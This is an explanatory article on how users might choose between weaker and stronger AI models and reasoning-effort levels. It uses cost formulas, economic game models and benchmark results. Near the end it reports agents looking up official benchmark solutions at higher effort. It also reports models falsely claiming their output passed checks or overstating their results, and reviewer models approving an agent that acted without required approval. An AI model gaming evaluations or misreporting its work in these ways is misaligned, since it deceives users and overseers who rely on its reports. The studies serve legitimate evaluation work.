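# Can ordinary users tell which tasks need a stronger AI model?

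## The choice between weaker and stronger models

AI chatbot companies usually offer several models. Some are fast and cheap to run, while others are slower and more expensive but do better on hard tasks. Many services also let users set how long a model reasons before it answers. The stronger options take more time and use up a subscriber's allowance faster, so people need a way to decide when to use them. A common rule is to save them for important tasks.

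One person asks a model to solve a hard logic puzzle for fun. Another asks how many millilitres of syrup to give a feverish child. A doctor has said to give 180 mg of the medicine, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 mL. The model may well get the puzzle wrong, but that would do no harm. The dose takes one line of arithmetic (180 ÷ 120 × 5 = 7.5 mL) that almost any current model gets right, but a misplaced decimal point could put the child in hospital.

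The dose calculation has high *stakes*, meaning the loss if an answer is wrong and nobody catches the error. The puzzle has high *difficulty*, meaning how likely models are to get a task wrong, whatever the consequences. A pharmacist who rechecks the dose lowers the stakes without making the calculation easier. Whether a stronger model would help depends on the *error reduction*, which is the weaker option's error rate on the task minus the stronger option's, and neither stakes nor difficulty determines that difference.

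Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model fails the puzzle 60% of the time and a strong one 20%, a reduction of 40 percentage points. On the dose question, the weak model might fail 0.2% of the time and the strong one 0.1%, a reduction of a tenth of a point. That smaller reduction may still be worth paying for, given the harm an overdose can do. Error reduction also doesn't always rise with difficulty. If someone asks for next week's lottery numbers, both models fail practically every time, so using the stronger one doesn't help. A person who can tell that a task is hard therefore still doesn't know whether a better model would help.

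### Model tier and reasoning effort

Users can get stronger performance by choosing a higher model tier or raising the reasoning effort. A *model tier* is one of several models of different strength and price from the same provider. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude models named Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. *Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before and while it answers. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains the difference from Anthropic's perspective. The choice of model determines a fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training, and therefore the range of what the model knows and can do. Effort determines how much work the model does on a request, including how many files it reads, tools it uses and steps it takes before reporting back. Raising effort therefore adds *test-time compute*,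 which is computation used when a model answers rather than when it is trained.

Model choice and effort level can substitute for each other. Anthropic advises users near their usage limit to lower the effort on a new model before switching to a smaller or older one, because a top model at low or medium effort "often outperforms an older model at high or maximum effort". It supports this with a hypothetical example rather than a measurement. In the example, a small model analysing lost customers misses a mid-quarter price change, and the user has to ask again.

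Developers have three main ways to produce effort levels, which they can combine. They can train the model on keywords, rewarding short reasoning when its instructions contain a word such as "low" and long reasoning when they contain one such as "high". They can set a budget, using software that counts the tokens (small units of text) in the reasoning, cuts it off at a limit and makes the model answer. Or they can subtract a little reward for each extra token during training, so that the model learns to stop sooner.

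The size of a budget should make little difference on an easy question, such as a simple sum, because a budget only limits reasoning that would have run past it. A keyword or a length penalty, however, can change how much work the model does on every question. Current effort settings seem to act more like a keyword. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different levels and concluded that effort acts "more like a fixed multiplier on computation" than like a ceiling, since the higher levels used far more tokens even on tasks that every level solved. Anthropic calls effort a "behavioral signal", and its newest models return an error if a developer tries to set a thinking budget manually, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. The company's user guides describe what the levels do, but not how training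 produced them.

The labels on these settings also have no fixed meaning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) warns that thinking time is not directly comparable between models, and it records that the same setting can change within one model. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users prefer faster responses. It also shortened Extended by mistake and did not fix this until February 4. Until then, people who picked Extended got less reasoning than the same setting had provided in December. Such changes make it harder for users to learn from experience which tasks need which level.

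### Who makes the choice

In *self-selection*, the user picks the model tier or effort level. A *router* is software that picks a model or effort level for each request. OpenAI made one the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, with GPT-5. In *self-routing*, the model itself picks its effort level from the task description before it starts. In *laddering*, the user or the software starts with a lower setting and moves to a higher one only if the result fails a check.

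Starting with a weaker model and moving to a stronger one if the answer fails may work for code that can be tested. A parent asking how much syrup medicine to give a child has no such test, because someone who could reliably check the dose would not have needed to ask.

Users also have trouble learning from past choices. Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as a *credence good*, an economist's term for a good, such as a car repair, whose buyer cannot tell even after using it whether it was needed. When a model answers correctly at the highest setting, the user still doesn't know whether a lower setting would have worked, and few people will run the question again to find out. Sun and colleagues write that users choose the level "by intuition, with no feedback on whether it was needed".

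### The controls on offer in December 2026

The models a user can choose from depend first on the user's plan. The table combines OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, updated in early December; Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model*, which lists the Claude plans as of June; and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, from late October.

| Service and plan | Models | Effort |
|---|---|---|
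| ChatGPT Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna only | A "Think" button |
| ChatGPT Plus | The latest GPT-6 version or GPT-5.6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High |
| ChatGPT Pro, Business, Enterprise | The same, plus GPT-6 Pro | Instant to Extra High, plus Pro |
| Claude Free | Haiku, Sonnet | An effort menu |
| Claude Pro and Max | Opus as well | Low, Medium, High, Extra high, Max, depending on the model |
| Gemini free | Flash-Lite only | Low, Medium, High |
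| Gemini AI Plus | Flash | Low, Medium, High |
| Gemini AI Pro and Ultra | Flash, Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | Low, Medium, High |

Free users of ChatGPT and Gemini can raise the effort but not the tier. ChatGPT's Think button runs the same Luna model for longer. It is unclear which Luna model this is, because OpenAI moved free users to GPT-6 Luna in October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but its December help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. Google took the choice of model away from free users in October. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, reported that they would have only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from October 9, and Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels*, found that their model menu had shrunk to "Auto". The same week, Google replaced the single Extended option with three thinking levels (GadgetBond,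 *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini*, 2026). Free Claude users have had more choice. They had two tiers in June, and a third-party guide from May, *Claude Opus 4.8 Effort Settings*, lists the effort control as available on every plan.

Paying ChatGPT users got their current slider on August 6, 2026. Its Instant, Medium, High and Extra High settings run the same model for increasingly long times. OpenAI lists Pro as the next thinking level, but it switches to a different, stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

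Five weeks after the slider appeared, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from Instant to the reasoning levels, except for safety reasons. In October it added that typing "think harder" in a message would not change the level either, so these subscribers now have to choose it themselves. Business users, however, have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking while Instant is selected, and OpenAI says administrators of Enterprise and university accounts may have their own routing controls.

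Users who never open the menu get the default setting. Claude labels a recommended effort level for each model "Default", and that level was High in May, according to the same third-party guide. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6, subscribers who had been on the latest model kept their old thinking level.

For subscribers, a stronger setting mostly uses up their allowance faster rather than raising their bill. Anthropic counts the tokens in the prompt, files, thinking and reply toward a user's limit. Its Max plan, which started at $100 a month in May, gives 5 to 20 times the usage of Pro. Google's limit depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat, and it refreshes every five hours until the user hits a weekly cap. Google warns that its Pro model and extended thinking use up the limit faster. Its AI Plus plan allows twice the free usage, and AI Pro allows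 four times. OpenAI gives free users unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, but caps use of the reasoning levels on paid plans. When a subscriber reaches a cap, ChatGPT may switch to another model. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at Medium for the rest of the week.

Waiting time is the least clearly described drawback of the higher levels. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives users an expected wait for each level. Anthropic tells people who choose Max to "expect longer response times", and Claude shows a timer while it works. OpenAI came closest to a figure in June 2025, when it recommended its o3-pro model for questions where "waiting a few minutes is worth the tradeoff". Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to begin its answer while it is still reasoning, which makes the wait at higher levels somewhat easier to tolerate.

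### What providers tell users

Nearly all of the companies' advice is about task difficulty. OpenAI offers Instant for "everyday questions", Think for "harder questions" and Pro for "difficult tasks and longer-running workflows". For Enterprise users, it recommends High for "more complex, multi-step work" and Extra High for "especially demanding tasks". Google's *Use Gemini Apps* assigns Flash-Lite to summaries and brainstorming and Pro to complex mathematics and coding. Anthropic tells people to raise the effort for complex tasks and lists where this helps most, including proofs, competition-level programming and detailed document analysis. That list is the closest any of the three companies comes to advice about reducing errors, though it includes no error rates. Anthropic also says that using Opus on a task Haiku could handle uses up tokens "for no gain".

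Anthropic and OpenAI mention the consequences of errors only in passing. Anthropic reserves Max for "the most difficult, correctness-critical work", so a task must meet both conditions. Elsewhere it invites users to spend more on "the tasks you decide are worth it". OpenAI has described extended reasoning as suited to cases "when depth and accuracy matter more", and it recommended o3-pro for "challenging questions where reliability matters more than speed".

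For the two requests, this advice and the common rule lead to opposite choices. A reader of the help pages would use a high setting for the logic puzzle and leave the dose question on the default, because Anthropic says that simple questions don't need extra effort. A person who saves the strong model for what matters would do the reverse. The companies have a financial interest in their advice, since under a flat subscription, every user who stays on a light setting saves the provider money. That doesn't make the advice wrong. On the invented numbers above, following it puts the extra computation where it prevents the most errors, but the advice doesn't address which errors are worth preventing.

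Both companies also recommend some trial and error. OpenAI tells users of its work and coding tools to "review the result before increasing effort", so that they raise the level by hand only if the result falls short. Anthropic suggests running a regular task at the default effort level and again one level lower, then comparing the results. It lists signs of too little effort, such as missed instructions or long tasks that end early. Signs of too much include padding, a scope that keeps growing, or a model that reaches the right answer but abandons it after further checking. These signs are useful for judging a report or a piece of code, but a short, tidy reply would show none of them even if the effort level were wrong.

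### Four questions that evidence can answer

Telling which tasks need a stronger model takes several skills, and an ordinary user can be good at one and bad at another. One is recognising how much a mistake would matter. Nearly everyone would see that a mistake about a child's medicine could be serious, but the stakes are less obvious in many requests, such as those about a clause in a tenancy agreement or a formula in a spreadsheet that other people will rely on.

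Whether users know how often a model makes errors is a matter of *calibration*, the match between how often someone expects an answer to be right and how often it is right. Choosing well takes more than calibration about one model, because error reduction is the difference between the two models' error rates, and the user normally sees only one answer.

Users may judge the stakes and error rates correctly and still not switch to a stronger model, because they dislike the wait or their weekly allowance is running low.

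A router, which is software that chooses a model for each request, can learn from thousands of graded answers which kinds of request a weak model gets wrong. No single user has that record. Researchers often compare routers with an *oracle router*, an imaginary one with advance information about which option will succeed, to see how much routers could still improve. But a router works from the text of the request, and sometimes only the user knows the stakes. "How many mL is 180 mg at 120 mg per 5 mL?" could come from a parent measuring a child's medicine or from a pupil doing homework.

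## When a stronger model is worth its cost in theory

Whether it is worth switching to a stronger model depends on the expected cost of each option. Someone who uses the weaker model pays its price, waits for its answer and runs some risk of a loss from an error. The stronger model raises the price and the wait but lowers the risk. The upgrade pays when

(weaker error rate − stronger error rate) × loss > extra price + cost of the extra wait.

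The left side of the formula is the error reduction multiplied by the stakes. Difficulty matters only through its effect on the two error rates. Dividing the extra cost by the error reduction gives the *break-even loss*, the smallest loss at which the upgrade is worth having.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives a similar rule for organisations choosing a model. It adds up the price of an answer, the waiting time multiplied by a "price of latency", and a "price of error" if the answer is wrong. The price of error is the amount the user would pay to avoid one mistake.

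### Finding the break-even loss

As an invented example, suppose a weaker model gets 4% of some kind of question wrong and a stronger one gets 2% wrong, but the stronger one costs 5 cents more per answer and takes a minute longer. Sun and colleagues value waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the mean US wage across all occupations in May 2025, so the extra minute costs about 56 cents. Upgrading then costs 61 cents per answer and prevents two errors in every hundred answers, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $30 (0.61 ÷ 0.02).

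A user who believes that the error rates are 1% and 0.5% is right that the stronger model halves the errors, but would put the break-even loss at $0.61 ÷ 0.005, or about $122. They would stay with the weaker model when a mistake would cost between $30 and $122, even though they should switch. The rule depends on the difference between the error rates in percentage points, so knowing that one model is "twice as reliable" is not enough to apply it.

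Waiting makes up over 90% of the extra cost in this example. If the user loses nothing by waiting, only the 5 cents remain and the break-even loss drops to $2.50. Sun and colleagues assume that the user can do nothing else while the model generates text. On that assumption, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the total cost of the long coding and terminal tasks they studied. They leave out queues and tool running time, which would raise that share, and they acknowledge that people often do other things while an agent works. A subscriber uses up part of a weekly allowance instead of paying the 5 cents, and the value of that part depends on what else they would have used it for.

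The loss in the rule comes only from errors that the user doesn't catch. If the user catches half of each model's errors, the uncaught error rates in the example fall to 2% and 1%, and the break-even loss doubles to about $61. But users may catch a smaller share of the stronger model's errors, perhaps because they are subtler. If a user catches half of the weaker model's errors and none of the stronger model's, 2% of the answers from either model are wrong and unnoticed, so the upgrade saves some retries but prevents no harm. Checking can also replace the upgrade, since the choice of model hardly matters once, for example, a pharmacist has rechecked the dose.

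The loss from an error is often the hardest part to put a number on. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis using data on American malpractice suits. They multiply an average payout of $500,000 by the estimated chance that a diagnostic error leads to a suit, about 1 in 1,500, which gives $333 per error. That is roughly what the doctor loses in payouts, but it leaves out nearly all the harm to patients who never sue, so a parent working out a dose should use a much higher figure.

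The same paper tested real models on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. If waiting was free, reasoning models were the better buy once a mistake cost more than 1 cent, according to the abstract, or 20 cents, according to the results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both sums are small, and Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available. That conclusion rests on models from 2025 or earlier and, more importantly, on questions where the reasoning models made far fewer errors. Where the stronger model prevents only one error per thousand tasks, the 61-cent upgrade above has a break-even loss of about $609. The advice is sound for tasks where the stronger model greatly reduces errors, but a user has to know which tasks those are.

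### Why difficulty is a poor guide

The Rasch model, a simple model from educational testing, shows how error reduction can change with difficulty. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty d on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

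Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, apply this to AI models. If the stronger model has ability θ₁ and the weaker one θ₂, the gain from switching is

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d).

The gain is largest when a question's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities. It shrinks towards zero as questions get easier or harder, because both models succeed on very easy questions and fail on very hard ones. The table shows the gain for abilities of 2 and 0, with the break-even loss for the same 61-cent upgrade.

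| Difficulty (d) | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct | Error reduction | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4.1 points | $15 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 22.2 points | $2.75 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points | $1.32 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 22.2 points | $2.75 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4.1 points | $15 |

The upgrade is worth the same at d = −3, where the weaker model nearly always succeeds, as at d = 5, where it nearly always fails. Even a user who could judge difficulty perfectly would gain little by saving the stronger model for the hardest questions.

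Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in benchmark results. They sorted questions by how many of 26 models failed them, then sent one fifth of the questions at a time to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Overall accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher when the expensive model answered the second-hardest fifth than when it answered the hardest fifth. Using the expensive model on the hardest fifth also cost more, because harder questions tended to get longer answers.

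They nevertheless think the hardest questions should go to the stronger model. They argue that users would want the more capable model to try, and would ask it themselves if they learned that a weaker one had answered. They call this a judgment and tell readers who disagree to ignore it. Using the stronger model makes sense when a failed attempt is still useful, as with a mostly complete proof. But when a question has a single right answer and a mistake would have consequences, an answer with a 95% chance of being wrong isn't much better than one with a 99% chance, so it is sensible to rely on neither.

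The Rasch model also simplifies by giving each AI model a single ability, so the stronger one has the better chance on every question. In practice, Sun and colleagues found that single runs at higher effort failed on some tasks that single runs at lower effort had solved.

### Harms that are hard to price

The break-even rule puts every loss in dollars, which is awkward when the loss is a child's health. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a way to avoid doing so. Their framework, *risk-adjusted deployment efficiency*, is meant for organisations that run AI systems, and it starts from a fuller version of the same accounts. The expected cost of a request is

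cost of running the model + cost of retries + cost of human review + Σ (probability of each kind of failure × its loss).

The framework subtracts this cost from the value of the completed work. A cheap model can score worse on this measure even without a serious failure, because it may require more retries and checking. Abbas and colleagues use a difference rather than a ratio because a ratio rewards systems that do very little very cheaply. In their example, one system completes 20% of requests at 1 cent each and another completes 90% at 10 cents each, with every completed request worth $1. The cheaper system delivers more value per dollar spent, but its net value is 19 cents per request, compared with 80 cents for the other system.

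The sum over failures includes only those with a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. Abbas and colleagues leave out severe harms, such as a serious clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, and cap their probability instead. A system that exceeds the cap is ruled out however much value it delivers. They argue that severe harms can often be ranked but not priced, and that adding a severity score to a sum of money produces a number with no meaningful unit. They also argue that many of these harms fall on people who never accepted the risk, and that a price would let an operator cause more harm whenever the savings were large enough. They say operators shouldn't set the caps alone, since looser caps make more systems look acceptable. They also say a cap should hold for every affected group, because an average can hide a high failure rate in one of them.

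A hospital with thousands of graded answers could apply such a cap, but a parent with one question about syrup could not. If the parent will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous dose, someone would have to see about 30,000 answers in a row without a dangerous error to be 95% confident that a model meets that standard. Applying a cap also requires knowing each model's actual error rate, while the break-even rule requires only the difference between the two rates. With the invented rates from the dose example, 0.2% and 0.1%, neither model would meet the parent's cap, and the parent would have to ask someone else.

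The parent can use a price of error here without knowing it exactly. The stronger model lowers the error rate on the dose question by a tenth of a percentage point, so at an extra cost of 61 cents the break-even loss is again about $609. Any parent would put the harm of an overdose above that, so the upgrade is worth it. Under the conditions Zellinger and Thomson assume, every cap corresponds to some price of error and every price to some cap, so both lead to the same choice. The correspondence fails when neither model meets the cap, because the better model is still preferable at a given price of error, but neither model is allowed under the cap. For one person, a cap is probably most useful as a rule of conduct, such as never giving medicine based on an unchecked answer.

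### Why experience teaches so little

Users will find it difficult to learn the error rates from experience because reasoning effort is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after use. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* to distinguish such goods from those that buyers can judge before paying, such as clothes, and those they can judge only by using them, such as wine.

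Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a broken-down car that needs only a small adjustment. If the garage replaces the engine instead, the car runs, and the owner can't tell that the cheaper repair would have worked. They call this *overtreatment*. *Undertreatment* is a repair too simple to fix the problem, and *overcharging* is billing for an expensive repair after doing a cheap one. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's family member.

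How much a user can learn about the reasoning effort a task needs depends on the setting they pick. If the lowest setting gives a correct answer, the user learns that it was enough that time. If it visibly fails, they learn that either the setting was too low or the question was beyond the model at any setting. Someone who always picks the highest setting never sees evidence that a lower one would have been enough, so they could overpay indefinitely.

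A chatbot user knows less about the result than a car owner, who can at least tell whether the car starts. The parent with the syrup can't tell whether 7.5 mL is right, and so can't detect undertreatment any more than overtreatment. Even a user who learned whether every answer was right would need about 1,100 graded answers from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 4% error rate from a 2% one in a standard statistical test.

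The comparison with doctors and mechanics is imperfect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that the seller can find out what the customer needs by diagnosis. An AI seller may not be able to tell how much reasoning effort a task needs, since Sun and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably pick their own effort level from a task description. Some of the usual remedies also work less well for chatbots. A car owner can ask to see the replaced part, and a warranty makes the garage pay for a repair that fails. Chatbot users can't inspect most of the reasoning they pay for, and a warranty is of little use to someone who doesn't notice the failure.

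### When the provider decides

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI providers who charge by the token can have an incentive to use more compute than is worthwhile for the user. In the paper's example, a provider can run its model in a low mode that is right 70% of the time and costs the provider 25 cents, or a high mode that is right 90% of the time and costs it $1. It charges 25% above cost for either mode. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, so they would be better off with the low mode, because the high mode is worth only 40 cents more to them but its price is 94 cents higher. The provider, however, earns 25 cents on the high mode and only 6 cents on the low one. Its only rival offers worse value in both modes, so the provider can choose the high mode without losing the customer.

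Most people who use chatbots pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the provider, rather than the user, saves money when a weaker model handles a task. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analyses this case as a game between one provider and one subscriber. The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model, which succeeds more often but is slower and costs more to run. The provider first chooses which model gets the task and, if it is the standard model, the probability of switching to the reasoning model after a failure. The user sees this policy and decides whether to retry after a failed answer or give up. Each attempt uses the provider's computation and the user's time. If the user gives up, the provider also incurs a penalty, because a disappointed user may cancel.

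The user's decision depends on whether an attempt is worth the wait, meaning that the value of the finished task times the chance of success exceeds the loss from the delay. If both models are worth waiting for, the user keeps trying whatever the provider does. If neither is, the user quits after the first failure. If only the reasoning model is, the user stays only if the provider is likely enough to escalate to it.

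An example with invented numbers shows how the user's and the provider's interests can differ. Suppose the standard model succeeds half the time, takes 20 seconds and costs the provider 1 cent per attempt, while the reasoning model succeeds 90% of the time, takes 30 seconds and costs 5 cents. The user's time is again worth $33.54 an hour.

If the task is worth $1 to the user, both models are worth waiting for. The standard model needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs the provider 2 cents and takes the user 40 seconds. With the reasoning model, it costs the provider 5.6 cents and takes the user 33 seconds. The user would be better off with the reasoning model, but the provider will choose the standard one.

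If the task is worth just 35 cents, only the reasoning model is worth the wait. By Mahmood's formula, the user will keep using the standard model as long as each failure carries at least a 22% chance of escalation. A provider that loses more than about 3 cents when a user gives up will offer exactly that minimum. The user then ends up about 1 cent worse off than if they had never asked, but would have ended up about 4 cents better off by going straight to the reasoning model.

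At a value of 20 cents, neither model is worth a second wait. The provider then chooses the reasoning model only if

(reasoning success rate − standard success rate) × penalty > extra cost of running the reasoning model.

The same break-even rule applies to the provider, with the provider's loss in place of the user's. If one abandoned task in 200 ends a $20 subscription, the expected loss per abandoned task is 10 cents, which is the threshold here. How much the task matters to the user affects the provider's calculation only through the chance that the user leaves.

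Mahmood also finds a case in which the provider gains by making its models slower. If an abandoned task costs the provider less than finishing it would, the provider can save money by making the wait long enough that users give up after one failure. In the $1 example, this saves money when the penalty is below 2 cents. The result describes an incentive and is not evidence that any company does this. Mahmood suggests, among other remedies, letting users opt out of routing and choose the model themselves, which helps only if they can choose well.

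### What the models assume about people

In Mahmood's game, the user always knows when an answer has failed, and a failure does no harm beyond wasting time. The game therefore suits a person trying to get a proof or a program to work. It doesn't cover errors that nobody notices, such as the misplaced decimal point that makes the dose question high-stakes. In the game, every retry also has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Zellinger and Thomson object to that assumption in earlier work on the cost of a correct answer, because a model that fails a particular question once may well keep failing it. If so, retries with the standard model are worth less than the game implies, and the case for starting with the reasoning model is stronger.

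The user in the game also knows both success rates and the provider's escalation policy, although Mahmood points out that real services may show which model answered but not the rest. Artola Velasco and colleagues allow for "boundedly rational" users, who usually choose the option that is best for them but sometimes make random errors centred on the right answer. The user who believed in error rates of 1% and 0.5% was instead wrong in a consistent direction, so the mistake won't average out over many choices. These models don't show how common such users are or how far off their beliefs tend to be, because they assume what the user knows.

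## Tests of whether stronger models and longer reasoning reduce errors

Researchers can give the same questions to two models, or to one model at two effort levels, and compare the number of errors.

Research on test-time compute grew quickly in 2024. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) summarises a finding from that year by Snell and colleagues that extra computation, if used well, let a small model outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model could partly solve. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du et al., 2025) credits OpenAI's o1, also released in 2024, with the wide interest in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. By 2025, researchers were already publishing ways to make these models stop sooner, because they could take more than twenty steps on a problem that needed three and sometimes end with a worse answer.

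### The same tasks at every effort level

Sun and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks and gave each model the same tasks at every effort level. Three of the models are tiers of GPT-5.6, named Luna, Terra and Sol from weakest to strongest. The others are Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Two of the benchmarks consist of single questions. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Tasks in the other two benchmarks take many steps. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks at a computer's command line, and the study used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, each a repair to real software.

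The study covers three model tiers from one provider, so it can separate the effect of a stronger model from that of longer reasoning. The table gives error rates calculated from the study's accuracy figures. Extra High was the highest reasoning level tested for these models because Max cost too much to run.

| Benchmark | Luna, Low | Luna, Extra High | Terra, Low | Terra, Extra High | Sol, Low | Sol, Extra High |
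|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 24.3% | 3.3% | 10.3% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 6.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.6% | 29.2% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 18.0% |

On the science questions, a user of Luna at Low could reduce the error rate by 9.2 percentage points by switching to Sol, or by 8.2 points by keeping Luna and raising the effort to Extra High. Doing both reduces it by only 11.3 points, because the two upgrades largely fix the same errors. More effort therefore helps less on Sol, where it removes only 2.1 points. If raising the effort cost 61 cents, as in the earlier example, it would be worth the money only when an error would cost the user more than about $7 on Luna or $29 on Sol.

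More reasoning effort did not raise every model's score. On Terminal-Bench, the open-weight model Inkling solved 42.7% of tasks with reasoning off and between 29.2% and 37.1% with it on. Kimi K3's score fell from 80.9% at High effort to 73.0% at Max. But each figure comes from one run of 89 tasks, so its margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way.

### Are the reversals just noise?

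Models often failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, even when their total score rose. Inkling solved 16 more science questions at Medium than at Low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at Low. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five between High and Extra High, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

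Each model attempted each terminal task only once per reasoning level. A model that solves a task half the time will often succeed at one level and fail at the next, even if the level makes no difference. Twenty such tasks would produce five losses and five gains on average. If each of Sol's 13 changes was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Sol's lower total at Extra High is therefore no evidence that this level is worse than High.

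Sun and colleagues checked the pattern on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks for which other researchers had published four runs per task at each level. They counted a task as solved if any of its four runs passed, so a task solved at one level was lost at the next only if all four runs there failed. For all five models, each step up a level still lost at least one task. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve between High and Extra High, so its total fell from 90 to 85.

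This stricter count still includes some noise. A model that solves a task a quarter of the time has about a 32% chance of failing it four times in a row (0.75⁴). Sun and colleagues say the reversals persisted "at rates comparable to chance", and they don't claim that higher effort lowers the chance of success on particular tasks. The break-even rule depends only on the net change in the error rate, so chance reversals don't affect it.

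The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven current models 100 simulated office tasks, three times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra at Max, solved 84% of the tasks at least once but only 50% all three times. So a user who gets one bad answer at the strongest setting can't conclude that the task was beyond the model.

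### What the extra effort pays for

In Sun and colleagues' tests, the highest reasoning level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level. Most increases were smaller. Sol's average cost on the software repairs rose from 27 cents to $1.24, partly because it made twice as many calls and each call processed a longer history. Switching reasoning off didn't always save money. On tasks it solved at every level, Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at Low, and made 21.5 calls on average compared with 5.4.

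On single questions, the effort setting can make little difference to the cost of a correct answer. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave AIME problems to Claude Sonnet 5 and found that a correct answer cost 8.7 cents with effort set to High and 7.7 cents with no effort level specified.

Higher effort also changed how the models worked. The SWE-Bench Pro files included each project's history, which sometimes contained the official repair. Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at Low and 75% at Extra High. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Sol's success rate had risen from 61.4% at Low to 77.3% at Extra High in the original version, but it was 59.1% at both levels in the corrected version. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate had risen 25 points with higher effort in the original version, but it fell about 7 points in the corrected one. These figures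 are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but much of the apparent benefit of effort on this benchmark probably came from looking up the answer. Users often want a model to look things up, but the files they provide rarely contain the solution.

The models also checked their own work more at higher effort, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. On one terminal task, Sol's Extra High run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's own test showed that it didn't, while the Low run passed. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), a separate study, tested AI agents that build statistical models. On one measure, 83% of one agent's runs reported better results than the evaluation found, with no sign of improvement as effort rose. These results give users little reason to think that a model's assurance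 that it has checked an answer is much more reliable at a higher setting.

Asking another model to check the work may not catch these errors. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled a workday well, without showing them the grading criteria. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In one case, an agent offered an advertiser a broadcast slot without the required approval, and all the reviewing models said it had handled the day well.

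### Does more reasoning make agents worse?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known negative result on reasoning effort. The team tested *agents*, which are models working through software that lets them use tools over many steps, on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They ran four models at two effort levels each. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Sun and colleagues repeat this claim. The actual result is weaker, because accuracy at higher effort was either equal or lower in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

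The models were also from 2025, and three of the four tests compared Claude models with no reasoning to the same models with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens. This budget is small by current standards. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages 11,400 tokens on an AIME problem at its effort setting of 100, according to Wei et al.

In tests of newer models, more effort rarely makes them worse overall, but the gains are often too small to detect. Barres and colleagues ran nine models at Low effort and at the highest effort level available. All nine scored higher at the highest level, by 1.7 to 26.3 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. For Claude Fable 5.2, the cost per task rose from $1.05 to $7.54, while its score rose by 8.7 points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

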